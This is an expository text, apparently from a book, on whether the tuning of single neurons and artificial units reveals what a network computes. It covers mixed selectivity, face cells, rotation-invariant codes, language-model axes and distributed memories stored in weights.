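The *exclusive-or* of two variables, each 0 or 1, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Deciding whether the two cells above differ is an exclusive-or problem, as was picking out key, spoon, cat and crab as a group in the dense code for eight objects.

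Suppose the network has one unit that carries a and another that carries b. A third unit that carries their product, ab, is active only when both are 1. The readout can now give the units weights of +1, +1 and −2:

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third unit has to combine the variables nonlinearly. A unit that carried a + b would respond to both variables but add nothing, since any weighted sum of a, b and a + b is also a weighted sum of a and b. If an ordinary artificial unit has weights of 1 and 1, a constant of −1 and a function that turns negative sums into zero, its activity is exactly the product ab for these inputs.

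*Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) describes the change geometrically. If every unit responds linearly to two binary variables, a and b, the activity patterns for their four combinations lie on a plane, and each pair that must be separated from the other occupies opposite corners. A nonlinear unit moves one corner off the plane, so the four points form a tetrahedron and a flat surface can separate any of them from the rest.

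The dimensionality of a representation is the number of axes needed to specify its points. Suppose two variables can each take 10 values. Cells that each respond to a single variable give at most 19 dimensions, counting one for the offset from zero. Cells that mix the variables nonlinearly can give up to 100, one for each combination of values. The specialised cells contain all the information about both variables, but a simple readout can't use much of it.

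### What the network gains and the observer loses

High dimensionality gives a network flexibility. Two binary variables, a and b, produce four combinations, which can be divided into a "respond" group and a "don't respond" group in 16 ways. A readout that applies a threshold to a weighted sum can produce 14 of these divisions from units for a and b alone, and all 16 if a unit for the product ab is added. With four variables, the readout can produce only 1,882 of 65,536 divisions, or about 3%, unless it also receives suitable nonlinear combinations of the variables. A network that already has such combinations can often learn a new task by changing only the readout's weights.

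Sharing cells between tasks would help explain how a limited area of cortex handles many tasks. Fusi and colleagues point out that training a monkey on a demanding task engages around 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If those cells were reserved for that task, the monkey would run out of cells after learning two or three tasks.

When a cell mixes variables, its tuning curve for one variable depends on the values of the others, as it did for the third unit of the dense code. The product unit ignores a when b is 0 and follows it perfectly when b is 1. Miller and Fusi (2013) write of cells with mixed selectivity that "there is no one message from such neurons." With 10 two-valued variables, someone recording one such cell might have to test 1,024 combinations, each several times, to describe it completely.

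A readout can be flexible even if each cell is easy to interpret. A local code with one cell for every combination would give the readout as much flexibility as a distributed code, but it would lack the distributed code's tolerance of damage and ability to generalise.

Random connections followed by a threshold produce a great deal of mixed selectivity, so there may be no informative explanation for why a particular cell prefers a particular combination. But Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that models with fixed random inputs only partly explained the selectivity of prefrontal cells. They got a better match by rewiring the network with a rule inspired by Hebbian learning, in which cells that are active together strengthen their connections.

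### Does the animal use the mixture?

An experimenter may find high dimensionality that the animal does not need. Noise can also create it, because random variation moves responses off the plane they would otherwise lie on. Rigotti and colleagues therefore estimated dimensionality by counting the ways of dividing the conditions into two groups that a linear readout could get right on trials not used to train it.

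The dimensionality of the prefrontal population was close to the maximum for the task when the monkeys responded correctly, but fell sharply on error trials. The pictures could still be decoded on those trials, so the monkeys had apparently seen and remembered them. The change was in the nonlinear part of the cells' responses, which suggests that the way cells mix task variables matters for behaviour.

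The evidence is good but correlational. A lapse of attention could both disrupt the mixed responses and cause the error in some other way. Fusi and colleagues also cite a drug study in which a moderate dose of amphetamine increased the separation of high-dimensional activity in prefrontal cortex and a larger dose reversed the effect. But a drug acts on many things at once, so the study cannot isolate the contribution of mixing.

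Extra dimensions can make a readout generalise worse. In another example from Fusi and colleagues, one cell responds to sound at the left ear and another to sound at the right, and the task is to judge which sound is louder. Only the difference between the cells' activities matters, but a readout trained on a few noisy examples may also pick up accidental differences in their overall activity and then misjudge new sounds. Reducing the two activities to one number, left minus right, prevents this. When a task depends on a single variable, the best representation contains only that variable, so specialised cells are an advantage.

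### Cells that seem to stand for a person

Some human neurons look much more like the high-level cells that Barlow expected. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, in patients with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. One unit responded to several photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all to other celebrities, animals or buildings. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. Researchers now call such neurons *concept cells*.

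Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found grandmother cells, because some units responded to more than one person or object and the patients saw only a tiny fraction of the things they knew. Also, if a patient knows 10,000 people and things and a cell responds to only one of them, a random set of 100 pictures has a 1% chance of including it. Finding pictures that activate cells in a short session therefore suggests that each cell also responds to many things the experimenters didn't show.

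Vaccari and colleagues regard such selective cells as a rare extreme in a continuous range of mixed responses. They may be right that these cells are rare, but mixing visual features at random would not readily produce a cell that responds both to a face and to the letters of a name. Even a few such cells therefore show that the region contains information about who someone is, separate from how that person appears. Finding this required recording cells one at a time and testing each with very different pictures of the same person.

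### What a face cell measures

Monkeys have patches in the inferotemporal cortex where most cells respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) examined how these *face cells* distinguish one face from another. Chang and Tsao showed monkeys 2,000 computer-generated faces and described each with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance after standardising shape.

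A typical cell's response rose steadily along one direction in this 50-dimensional space and barely changed along directions perpendicular to it. In effect, the cell computed a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. Tuning in motor cortex is similar, since b + k cos θ is a weighted sum of the three coordinates of the movement. One cell's response is also ambiguous in a similar way, because very different faces can produce the same response if they have the same position along the cell's preferred direction. Using the responses of 205 cells, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces that closely resembled the ones the monkeys had seen.

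Their result rules out the idea that each of these cells represents one individual. It is still a success for single-cell analysis, because each cell's axis gives a compact, testable description of what the cell contributes.

Researchers are less certain what those axes measure. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded responses in and around the face patches to hundreds of faces and other objects. A cell's responses to the other objects alone predicted how strongly it would prefer faces, a relationship that an experiment using only faces would have missed. Artificial networks trained on general objects accounted for this relationship better than networks trained to classify faces. The cells seem to respond to general properties of objects that faces have in abundance.

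### Specialised parts of a distributed code

A distributed code can still contain specialised parts. Brain damage can leave patients unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise other things fairly well, which supports the idea that human vision has specialised parts. But experimenters can decode other objects from face-selective regions, and faces from other regions, although the brain may not use that information.

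Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, looked for the same combination in an artificial network. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs, without category labels, to produce similar activity for altered versions of the same photograph and distinguishable activity for different photographs. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units became selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained network, 14.6% of the units were selective, but their preferences were weaker and did not hold up on a new set of pictures.

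Next, they silenced each group of selective units in turn and measured how well a readout could recognise 1,000 kinds of object. The pattern of losses across object categories differed from group to group, with an average pairwise correlation of only 0.02. Units with similar preferences therefore had related functions, although nothing in the training required units to specialise.

The experiment supports using selectivity as a guide to function, at least for groups of units in this kind of network, but it does not imply that each unit can be interpreted on its own. Prince and colleagues argue that each unit's tuning depends partly on the other units in its layer, because together they have to represent the full range of images.

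### How widespread is mixing?

These findings have moved much of the field from the neuron doctrine towards a *population doctrine*, which treats groups of neurons, rather than single neurons, as the functional units of the nervous system. The two doctrines make different predictions about the cells within one area. If cells are specialists, their responses should fall into a few recognisable groups, but if most cells respond to mixtures of variables, the responses should vary continuously.

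Most evidence from the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in movement, navigation and decisions, suggests that individual cells respond to a mixture of variables. In one experiment that Vaccari and colleagues review, rats judged the rate of a series of flashes, clicks or both. Few cells responded only to the type of stimulus or only to the rat's choice, but a linear readout could easily decode both from the population. Parietal cells in a patient with tetraplegia were only partly mixed. Different groups of cells represented hand and shoulder movements, but within each group, cells mixed the side of the body with whether the patient imagined or attempted the movement.

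The degree of mixing also differs between areas. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, found nonlinear mixed selectivity more often in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task than in their parietal cortex. More prefrontal cells acquired selectivity as a trial went on.

Until recently, comparisons across the whole cortex were difficult because laboratories used different tasks. The International Brain Laboratory (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from 279 brain areas in 139 mice performing the same task. Each mouse turned a wheel according to which side of a screen showed a striped pattern, and could also learn which side was currently more likely. Activity related to the coming movement appeared in almost every area. A cell in a visual area may therefore also carry information about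 the animal's next movement.

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these recordings to compare more than 14,000 units in 43 cortical regions. Across the whole cortex, cells fell into groups that reflected the regions' anatomical connections. Within single regions, clear groups were rare and limited to primary sensory areas, the first cortical areas to receive signals from the senses. Regions with less grouping tended to have higher-dimensional activity.

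A cell's location therefore gives some indication of what it responds to, but sorting the cells within a region into functional types will often fail outside the primary sensory areas. This conclusion comes from one species and one fairly simple task. Vaccari and colleagues warn that a cell that looks specialised in one task may respond to more variables in another, so a richer task might break up some of the remaining groups. It could also reveal groups that differ only in variables that stayed constant in the wheel task.

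## Why can the tuning of one unit mislead about what a network computes?

Even a complete and accurate tuning curve describes only what makes a cell respond. It doesn't show where the cell's signal goes, what other cells send to the same place, or whether the network would have worked just as well with different tuning. This is true even of a cell with one clear preference, though such a cell looks much easier to interpret than one that responds to a mixture.

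### Edge detectors without edges

In 1962 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells in the cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges at a particular angle than to spots of light. Researchers generally assumed that these cells detect the outlines of objects. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) pointed out two difficulties with this assumption in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*. Outlines are rare in images, yet most cells in visual cortex prefer bars and edges. The cells also respond, though less strongly, to texture and to gradual changes in brightness, and these weaker responses might also carry useful information.

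Gradual changes in brightness are a clue to shape. A ball under a lamp is brightest where its surface faces the lamp and darkens as the surface curves away. At each point, a surface has two principal curvatures, the largest and the smallest, measured along lines at right angles to each other. On a ball with a radius of 5 cm, both are 0.2 per cm. On a cylinder with the same radius, one is 0.2 per cm and the other is 0.

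Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained an artificial network to work out these curvatures from images. Its 122 input units, modelled on cells with the centre-surround fields that Kuffler had mapped in the retina, fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 output units that represented the curvatures and their orientation. The weights started out random, and for each image a learning algorithm compared the output with the correct answer and adjusted all the weights slightly to reduce the error. In a longer account from 1990, the surfaces were elliptic paraboloids, which are rounded like a bowl, and the network had to give the right answer whatever the direction of the light.

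The network was trained only to output correct curvatures from images of smooth surfaces. Yet its hidden units developed receptive fields similar to those of the cortical cells that researchers took for edge or bar detectors. An experimenter who tested these units with bars of light, as Hubel and Wiesel had tested cells, would probably have classified them as edge or bar detectors too.

One unit could suit both jobs. Suppose it has weights of −1, −1, +1 and +1 on four neighbouring points of an image.

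| Image | Luminance at the four points | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Flat surface, evenly lit | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0 |
| Edge between dark and bright | 10, 10, 20, 20 | 20 |
| Curved surface with shading | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 8 |

The unit responds most strongly to the edge, so a researcher measuring its tuning would label it an edge detector. But the response of 8 also carries information about curvature, because under the same light a more sharply curved surface produces a steeper change in brightness. Doubling the light would double the response to 16 without changing the curvature, so later units would have to combine it with other responses to determine the curvature.

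Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that an investigator also needs to know a unit's *projective field*, which is the set of later units it influences and how strongly it influences them. Suppose the unit in the table excites a later unit that has a threshold of 15 and helps trace outlines. The first unit then works as an edge detector, and its response to shading has no effect. If it instead feeds units that estimate curvature, its response to shading is what matters. The first unit has the same receptive field in both cases, and it could do both jobs at once.

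In an artificial network, researchers can read a unit's projective field from its outgoing weights. Lehky and Sejnowski also knew what the output units represented, because they had chosen what those units would represent. In the cortex, a cell's outgoing connections are hard to trace and usually lead to other cells whose function is just as uncertain.

The network is a counterexample to inferring what a network computes from the tuning of its units. It doesn't establish that cells in visual cortex compute curvature, and a network with 27 hidden units is very different from a cortex. But similar receptive fields have since appeared in networks trained on other tasks. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes how tuning to striped patches at a particular angle, which is characteristic of many cells in the primary visual cortex, appears in the early layers of deep networks trained on later tasks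 such as recognition. If many tasks produce the same tuning, we can infer little from it about which task a network performs.

Choosing better test images can correct a mistaken description of a cell's receptive field, but it would not solve this problem. In the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, the neuroscientist Binxu Wang warns that it is tempting to call a cell that responds to a cat a "cat neuron", when people chose the pictures and may have missed what the cell responds to most. She and Carlos Ponce therefore used a generative image model and let the cell's responses guide which pictures came next. In the shading network, however, the receptive fields were known exactly, and the function still couldn't be inferred from them.

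### Commands spread over many cells

The neuroscientist David Robinson found a different problem in the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. These circuits are well suited to studying cells one at a time because physiologists already know what the circuits are for. Robinson explains in *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements* that opposing eye muscles never tense together and that the load on them never changes. One equation can therefore relate the firing of a motoneuron, a cell that drives a muscle, to the position and velocity of the eye, but no equation this simple works for an arm.

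Three systems send velocity commands to the motoneurons. The pursuit system follows a moving target. The vestibulo-ocular reflex turns the eyes against a movement of the head, so that the view stays still. The saccadic system makes the eyes jump from one target to the next. An engineer would draw three boxes with an arrow from each to the motoneurons. But when physiologists recorded from cells in this region, they found firing rates of the form

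R = R₀ + rₚEₚ + rᵥEᵥ + rₛEₛ,

where R₀ is the cell's high background rate and Eₚ, Eᵥ and Eₛ are the eye velocities that the pursuit, vestibular and saccadic systems command. The coefficients rₚ, rᵥ and rₛ vary from cell to cell in a seemingly random way.

An example with just two cells and two commands shows how this can work. The pursuit command is p, the vestibular command is v, and each cell's activity is its change from its background rate.

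| Situation | p | v | Cell 1: 0.8p + 0.2v | Cell 2: 0.2p + 0.8v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes follow a target, head still | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Head turns, eyes stay on a fixed point | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Head turns along with the target | 10 | −10 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

The sum is always p + v, the command the muscles need, although neither cell carries it alone. In the last row the eyes should stay still in their sockets, and they do, because the changes in the two cells' firing cancel at the motoneuron. Someone recording only from cell 1 would see it fire above its background rate and might well conclude that it was commanding a movement.

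The cells could also divide the commands in many other ways. If 100 cells feed a motoneuron equally, they have 300 coefficients in total, but these need to meet only three conditions, one for each command, to produce the right total. Tidy coefficients would be a coincidence unless something else favoured them. In 1989 Thomas Anastasio and Robinson trained an artificial network on this problem from random weights, and its hidden units followed the same equation as the recorded cells.

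They then trained a network on the geometry of the reflex. Its inputs came from the four vertical semicircular canals, the inner-ear organs that sense these head rotations, and its outputs went to motoneurons for four eye muscles. Each unit has a sensitivity axis, the axis of rotation that changes its firing most. In the usual mathematical description, a series of matrices, the cells in between should have fixed axes somewhere between those of a canal and a muscle. In the trained network, the hidden units' axes pointed in a variety of directions, and recordings from cats confirmed this. Physiologists often ask which coordinate system a neuron is working in. Robinson doubted that this question was meaningful, because the hidden units did not behave as if they belonged to any coordinate system.

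The same thing happened with the position of the eye. Against a constant load, a muscle needs a steady signal to hold the eye where it is, so the brainstem has to convert velocity into position by adding it up over time. A command of 10 degrees per second for half a second, for example, adds up to 5 degrees. Because the eye lags behind its muscles, the motoneurons need a combination of both signals:

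command = position + T × velocity,

where T is a constant that depends on how slowly the eye responds. In a network that David Arnold and Robinson trained to produce this command, every hidden unit carried both position and velocity, in varying proportions, much as the recorded cells do. A diagram with a box for the adding-up and a separate path for velocity gives the right output. So does a quite different diagram with a feedback loop around a model of the eye. The trained network had both forward and feedback connections, and Robinson suspected that asking which diagram was correct might be irrelevant.

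### Is it futile to study cells one at a time?

In *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992), Robinson argued that hidden units contain "bits and scraps of signals" that give only obscure hints about what the network does. He concluded that trying to explain a real neural network cell by cell is futile, and that researchers may have to settle for understanding the brain at higher levels of organisation. He expected single cells to become even harder to interpret as tasks grew more complex.

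Robinson's examples support a weaker claim, that single-cell recording was a poor way to discover what the circuit was for but a good way to check an account of how it worked. He could make sense of the mixtures because he already knew the three commands and could study the movements they produce. Once he knew these things, he could get the coefficients from single-cell recordings. The recordings were also the evidence that his trained networks resembled the brainstem.

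The journal published the article with replies from other researchers. In one reply, *Nonlinear dynamical systems theory and engineering neural network*, Tsuda (1992) agreed that neither single-cell recordings nor a mathematical description of inputs and outputs would be enough. But he thought Robinson had dismissed single cells before considering how their activity changes over time. Some cells in the primary visual cortex respond to every orientation at first and become selective later, while others change their preferred orientation. Other recordings suggested that the time course of a cell's spikes could carry information about several properties of an image at once. If so, signals that look mixed in an average firing rate might be separable in time.

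Tsuda accepted that one cell could separate only a few signals in this way, and that a complete code would need a population of cells. In the rabbit's olfactory bulb, where the brain first processes smells, information about an odour lies in the spatial pattern of activity across the whole bulb. He thought the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a system's state changes over time, could help explain how such a network processes information.

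Tsuda also disagreed with Robinson about which problem is harder. Robinson thought investigators could often say what a system does but would struggle to say how. Tsuda thought it was harder to say what the brain is doing. The designer of a computer decides in advance what each part is for, whereas an investigator of the brain has to start with an assumption. A model that performs the assumed job can make the assumption more plausible, but Tsuda did not think experiments could confirm it directly. Eye movements are an unusually easy case because everyone agrees on what the eyes should do when the head turns. Tsuda's worry seems more serious than Robinson's for most of the cortex.

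### Rotating a code without changing the output

In Robinson's example, the cells could have carried other mixtures of the same commands. Linear algebra gives a more general version of this point. If we rotate all the activity patterns together, in the space that has one axis for each unit, each unit's activity changes, but the distances between the patterns stay the same. If we also rotate the weights of a linear readout, its output stays the same too:

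(Qw) · (Qx) = w · x,

where x is the activity pattern, w is the list of readout weights, Q is the rotation, and the dot stands for the weighted sum.

Suppose one unit responds only to red light and another only to green, and a readout gives them weights of 1 and 2. If we replace their activities, a and b, with 0.8a − 0.6b and 0.6a + 0.8b, a rotation of about 37°, the readout needs weights of −0.4 and 2.2 to produce the same output.

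| Input | Original activities | Original output | Rotated activities | Rotated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (10, 0) | 10 | (8, 6) | 10 |
| Green | (0, 10) | 20 | (−6, 8) | 20 |
| Both | (10, 10) | 30 | (2, 14) | 30 |

Before the rotation, each unit has a single preferred colour. Afterwards, the first unit's activity rises for red and falls for green, and the second responds to both. The rotation changes every tuning curve but leaves the output the same. If the units only add up weighted inputs, different incoming weights are enough to produce the rotated activities. Training that rewarded only the output would not favour either version, so the tuning of an individual unit would be an accident of training.

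The possibility that the axes defined by single cells are arbitrary is more unsettling than mixed selectivity alone. A cell might respond to a particular mixture of features for a reason, but if the axes are arbitrary, even a cell's simple preference is due to chance.

### Why some axes may be special

The argument fails if the units are nonlinear. Suppose the rotated units in the table cannot have negative activity, so that −6 becomes 0. The readout for green light then gives 2.2 × 8 = 17.6 instead of 20. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) showed in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that networks with nonlinear units, unlike linear networks, cannot in general undo an arbitrary rotation of their activity.

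This may help explain why Robinson's cells were so untidy. The nerve fibres from the semicircular canals typically fire at about 100 spikes per second when the head is still, and later cells in the circuit also have high background rates. A change of −6 lowers such a cell's rate from 100 to 94, which is still well above zero. The circuit therefore behaves almost linearly, and a wide range of mixtures would work equally well. Cells that are usually almost silent reach their thresholds much more often, so the choice of mixture should matter more.

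A network has a *privileged basis* if something in it makes certain axes different from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term for layers in which features are encouraged to line up with the units. In the vectors that many language programs use to represent words, there is no reason to expect one axis to differ from any other direction. Even in layers with a privileged basis, features often don't line up with the units.

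*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the nonlinear function matters. It describes networks given new nonlinear functions, which favoured directions other than the units' own axes. After training, activity clustered around the new directions instead of the units' axes. The favoured directions therefore depend on the function, so an investigator can't assume that they line up with single units.

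A brain could also favour some axes because they save energy and wiring. In the colour example, red light activates one unit before the rotation, with a total activity of 10, and two units after it, with a total of 14. A later unit that responds only to red needs one connection before the rotation and two after it, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. In a network of 1,000 units, a random rotation would replace that one connection with connections from nearly all of them. Spikes use energy and connections take up space, so these codes are not equally good for a brain even if they carry the same information.

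In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether real systems have such axes. They took two systems that respond to the same inputs, such as two people's brains, and matched each unit in one to the most similar unit in the other. They then measured how well each pair agreed on inputs not used for the matching, and repeated the test with one system's activity randomly rotated. If the axes are arbitrary, the rotation should not change the agreement, because it preserves all the distances between activity patterns.

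Khosla and colleagues found that axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that processed the same sense. The axes also reduced the number of active neurons and the amount of wiring, and improved generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. This is good evidence that tuning in sensory systems is not arbitrary. However, some of the agreement is between voxels, small blocks of tissue in a brain scan that each contain a very large number of neurons, so it may not hold for individual cells.

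Consistent tuning also does not solve the problem seen in the shading network, where a unit's tuning did not reveal its function. Edge-like receptive fields recur in many networks and animals, which suggests that they are useful, but they could be useful for finding outlines, estimating curvature or many other things.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of axes affects performance. They trained 180 networks to sort small photographs into ten classes, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The matching networks classified more accurately whichever layer the experimenters targeted, and the difference was larger for deeper layers.

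Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for the idea that nonlinear units make some axes better than others. The evidence is indirect because the experiment varied the match with the reference network, not the nonlinear function. Their measure of matching also included both individual units and the population as a whole, so the better networks may have benefited partly from copying a good arrangement of activity patterns, which a rotation would have preserved.

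### Language models fall in between

Language models offer a harder test because the rotation argument should apply to their main pathway better than to most networks. In this pathway, the *residual stream*, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, and no nonlinear function acts on those numbers one at a time. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) applied the matching test to 12 models from six families. It compared one model's responses to 627 sentences with those of the others and found an average correlation of 0.27 between matched units. A random rotation reduced the correlation to 0.25. The difference was small but went the same way in all 12 comparisons.

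Matching the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences gave a similar result. The correlations were low, at 0.065 and 0.071 in two experiments, and rotation reduced them to 0.054 and 0.052. In most of the models, the original axes were also a better match than rotated axes for properties that people can name, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how strongly a word relates to each of the senses.

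De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that produced the best match. That rotation did better than the original axes in every model and comparison, usually by a wide margin. Studying single units in the residual stream is therefore more informative than studying random directions, but much less informative than studying well-chosen ones.

In models of five sizes, the original axes had almost no advantage before training, but their advantage grew during it. One possible cause is Adam, a common training method that scales the adjustment to each weight separately and so treats the units' own axes differently from other directions. The original axes come much closer to the best possible match in image networks and the sensory parts of the brain than in language models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require the same units to serve more purposes at once, from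 grammar to meaning, although the difference could also be peculiar to current language models.

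## Can what is stored in connection weights be read?

A network's knowledge is stored in its weights, so recording its activity reveals only the knowledge it uses for the current input. In a brain, the weights are also hard to measure because an electrode records spikes rather than the strengths of thousands of synapses. In an artificial network, anyone with the file can see the exact value of every weight, but the values are still hard to interpret because each weight usually helps store many memories.

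### Two memories in the same connections

An associative memory is a network that can complete a pattern it has learned when given part of it. Take four units that are each either +1 or −1, and two patterns to store:

p = (1, 1, −1, −1) and q = (1, −1, 1, −1).

A simple learning rule sets the weight between two units by multiplying their values in each pattern and adding up the products.

| Units | Product in p | Product in q | Weight |
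|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Each unit then takes the sign of its weighted input. If we set the first two units to 1 and 1 and leave the others at 0, units 3 and 4 each receive −2 and become −1, which completes p. If we start with 1 and −1, unit 3 receives +2 and unit 4 receives −2, which completes q. Once either pattern is complete, it no longer changes.

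Both memories depend on the same two connections, so we can't assign either connection to just one memory. If we cut the connection between units 1 and 4, those units lose their input in both memories. The four zero weights are just as uninformative. Each is the sum of a +1 from one memory and a −1 from the other, which makes it look the same as a connection that learned nothing.

An observer who has only the weights also cannot tell which patterns the network was taught. The weights make units 1 and 4 take opposite values, and likewise units 2 and 3. Four patterns satisfy this: p, q, and the same two with every sign reversed. Storing p and the reverse of q would have produced the same weights.

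We can still erase the memory q, but only if we know q. If we subtract its products from the weights, p stays stable and q does not. This changes all six weights, including the four that were zero.

### Are there separate beliefs in a network?

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used this kind of sharing to argue that if human memory works like certain artificial networks, then beliefs, as people ordinarily think of them, do not exist.

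On the ordinary view, a person can gain or lose a belief more or less by itself. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The ordinary view also holds that beliefs and desires cause things individually. If Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her assistant, either desire would take her to the office, but it still makes sense to ask which one actually did on a given day.

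Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge whether 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true. It learned all 16 and also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set. What it had learned was stored in 68 weights and five constants, many of which contributed to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it made no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular sentence had helped produce a given answer.

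They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no identifiable part held the extra sentence. However, the extra sentence may not explain much of the difference, because two networks trained on identical sentences from different random starting weights can also end up with very different weights.

Ramsey and colleagues rejected the idea that a belief is the activity pattern that a sentence evokes in the hidden units, even though each sentence has its own pattern. They argued that a belief can last for years, as most readers' belief that kangaroos are marsupials has, but a network has only one activity pattern at a time. They also rejected the idea that a belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because they saw no way to separate the causal effects of one such disposition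 from those of another. They conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if the weights turned out to encode each sentence separately in some hidden way.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, identified a gap in the argument that, because no distinct part of the network represents a given proposition, the representation of that proposition causes nothing. The conclusion follows only if a cause has to be a distinct part. Egan's counterexample is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists can treat as one cause of the disease even if the chemical structure that realises it is not a natural unit in biochemistry.

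In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) offered a network as a counterexample to the 1990 argument. They took the argument's central idea to be that when the connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. Egan describes their network as a very simple one in which a single distributed representation can be added or deleted.

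The four-unit memory is a similar example. While the network holds p, the products from p contribute +3 to unit 1's input and the products from q contribute −1, for a total of +2. The two memories share their connections, but each makes its own contribution, and here q's works slightly against the recall of p.

A critic could answer that whatever can be separated in this way was never truly distributed. The separation does depend on p and q being perpendicular (p · q = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0), and memories that overlapped more would interfere more. So the 1990 argument probably fails as a claim that distributed memories cannot be separate causes. It holds up better as a claim about what an observer can find by inspecting weights, because calculating the two contributions required knowing p and q in advance.

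### Memories that last a few seconds

The weights in these examples stay fixed after learning, but real synapses also change strength from moment to moment, and a brain might use these changes to remember something briefly. *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks, 2008) develops this idea in a model where the cells that represent an item can fall almost silent while their synapses hold the memory. Many neuroscientists had assumed that the cells must keep firing for the item to stay in mind.

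The strength of a connection in the model is proportional to u × x, where x is the fraction of the synapse's transmitter that is available and u is the fraction of that available transmitter that a spike releases. Each spike uses up transmitter, which lowers x, and leaves calcium in the nerve ending, which raises u. The transmitter recovers with a time constant of about 0.2 seconds, while u falls back more slowly, with a time constant of about 1.5 seconds. For example, a burst of spikes might raise u from 0.2 to 0.8 and lower x from 1 to 0.2.

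| Time | u | x | u × x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the burst | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Just after it | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1 second later | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 3 seconds later | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 5 seconds later | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

After a second of silence, the connections among the cells that fired are about two and a half times as strong as usual. If all the cells now receive the same weak input, the cells that fired earlier excite one another more than the rest do, and they can fire together again. This firing recovers the memory and strengthens the connections again, so occasional bursts can keep an item in memory for much longer than 1.5 seconds.

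An experimenter recording these cells during the silent second could conclude that the memory was gone or stored elsewhere. To detect it, the experimenter would have to send in a signal and see which cells responded. The theory shows that known properties of synapses could hold a memory this way, but not how much of working memory depends on them, and many cells do keep firing while an animal remembers something.

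### What a wiring diagram predicts

A *connectome* is a map of all the connections between cells in a piece of nervous tissue. Researchers make one by slicing the tissue very thinly and tracing the cells through electron microscope images. The number of synapses between two cells roughly indicates how strong their connection is, but the map leaves out other things that affect activity, such as how quickly a cell responds.

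Because of these omissions, two circuits with the same wiring diagram can behave very differently. Suppose a unit excites itself through a connection of weight 1, and at each step its activity is g times its input, where g is a property of the cell. If g is 1, an activity of 8 stays at 8 indefinitely, so the unit acts as a memory. If g is 0.5, the activity goes 8, 4, 2, 1 and soon disappears.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tried to use knowledge of the task to make up for the missing information. They built an artificial network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fruit fly's visual system. They assumed that cells of one type share the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They trained the network to detect motion in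 video clips, adjusting those numbers but not the wiring. The training used no recordings of neural activity.

The model cells agreed well with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light or to dark, and the typical prediction from the ten best of 50 trained networks was right for all 32. These networks also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as the first in the pathway to respond selectively to a particular direction of motion, with no such selectivity in the cells that provide their input.

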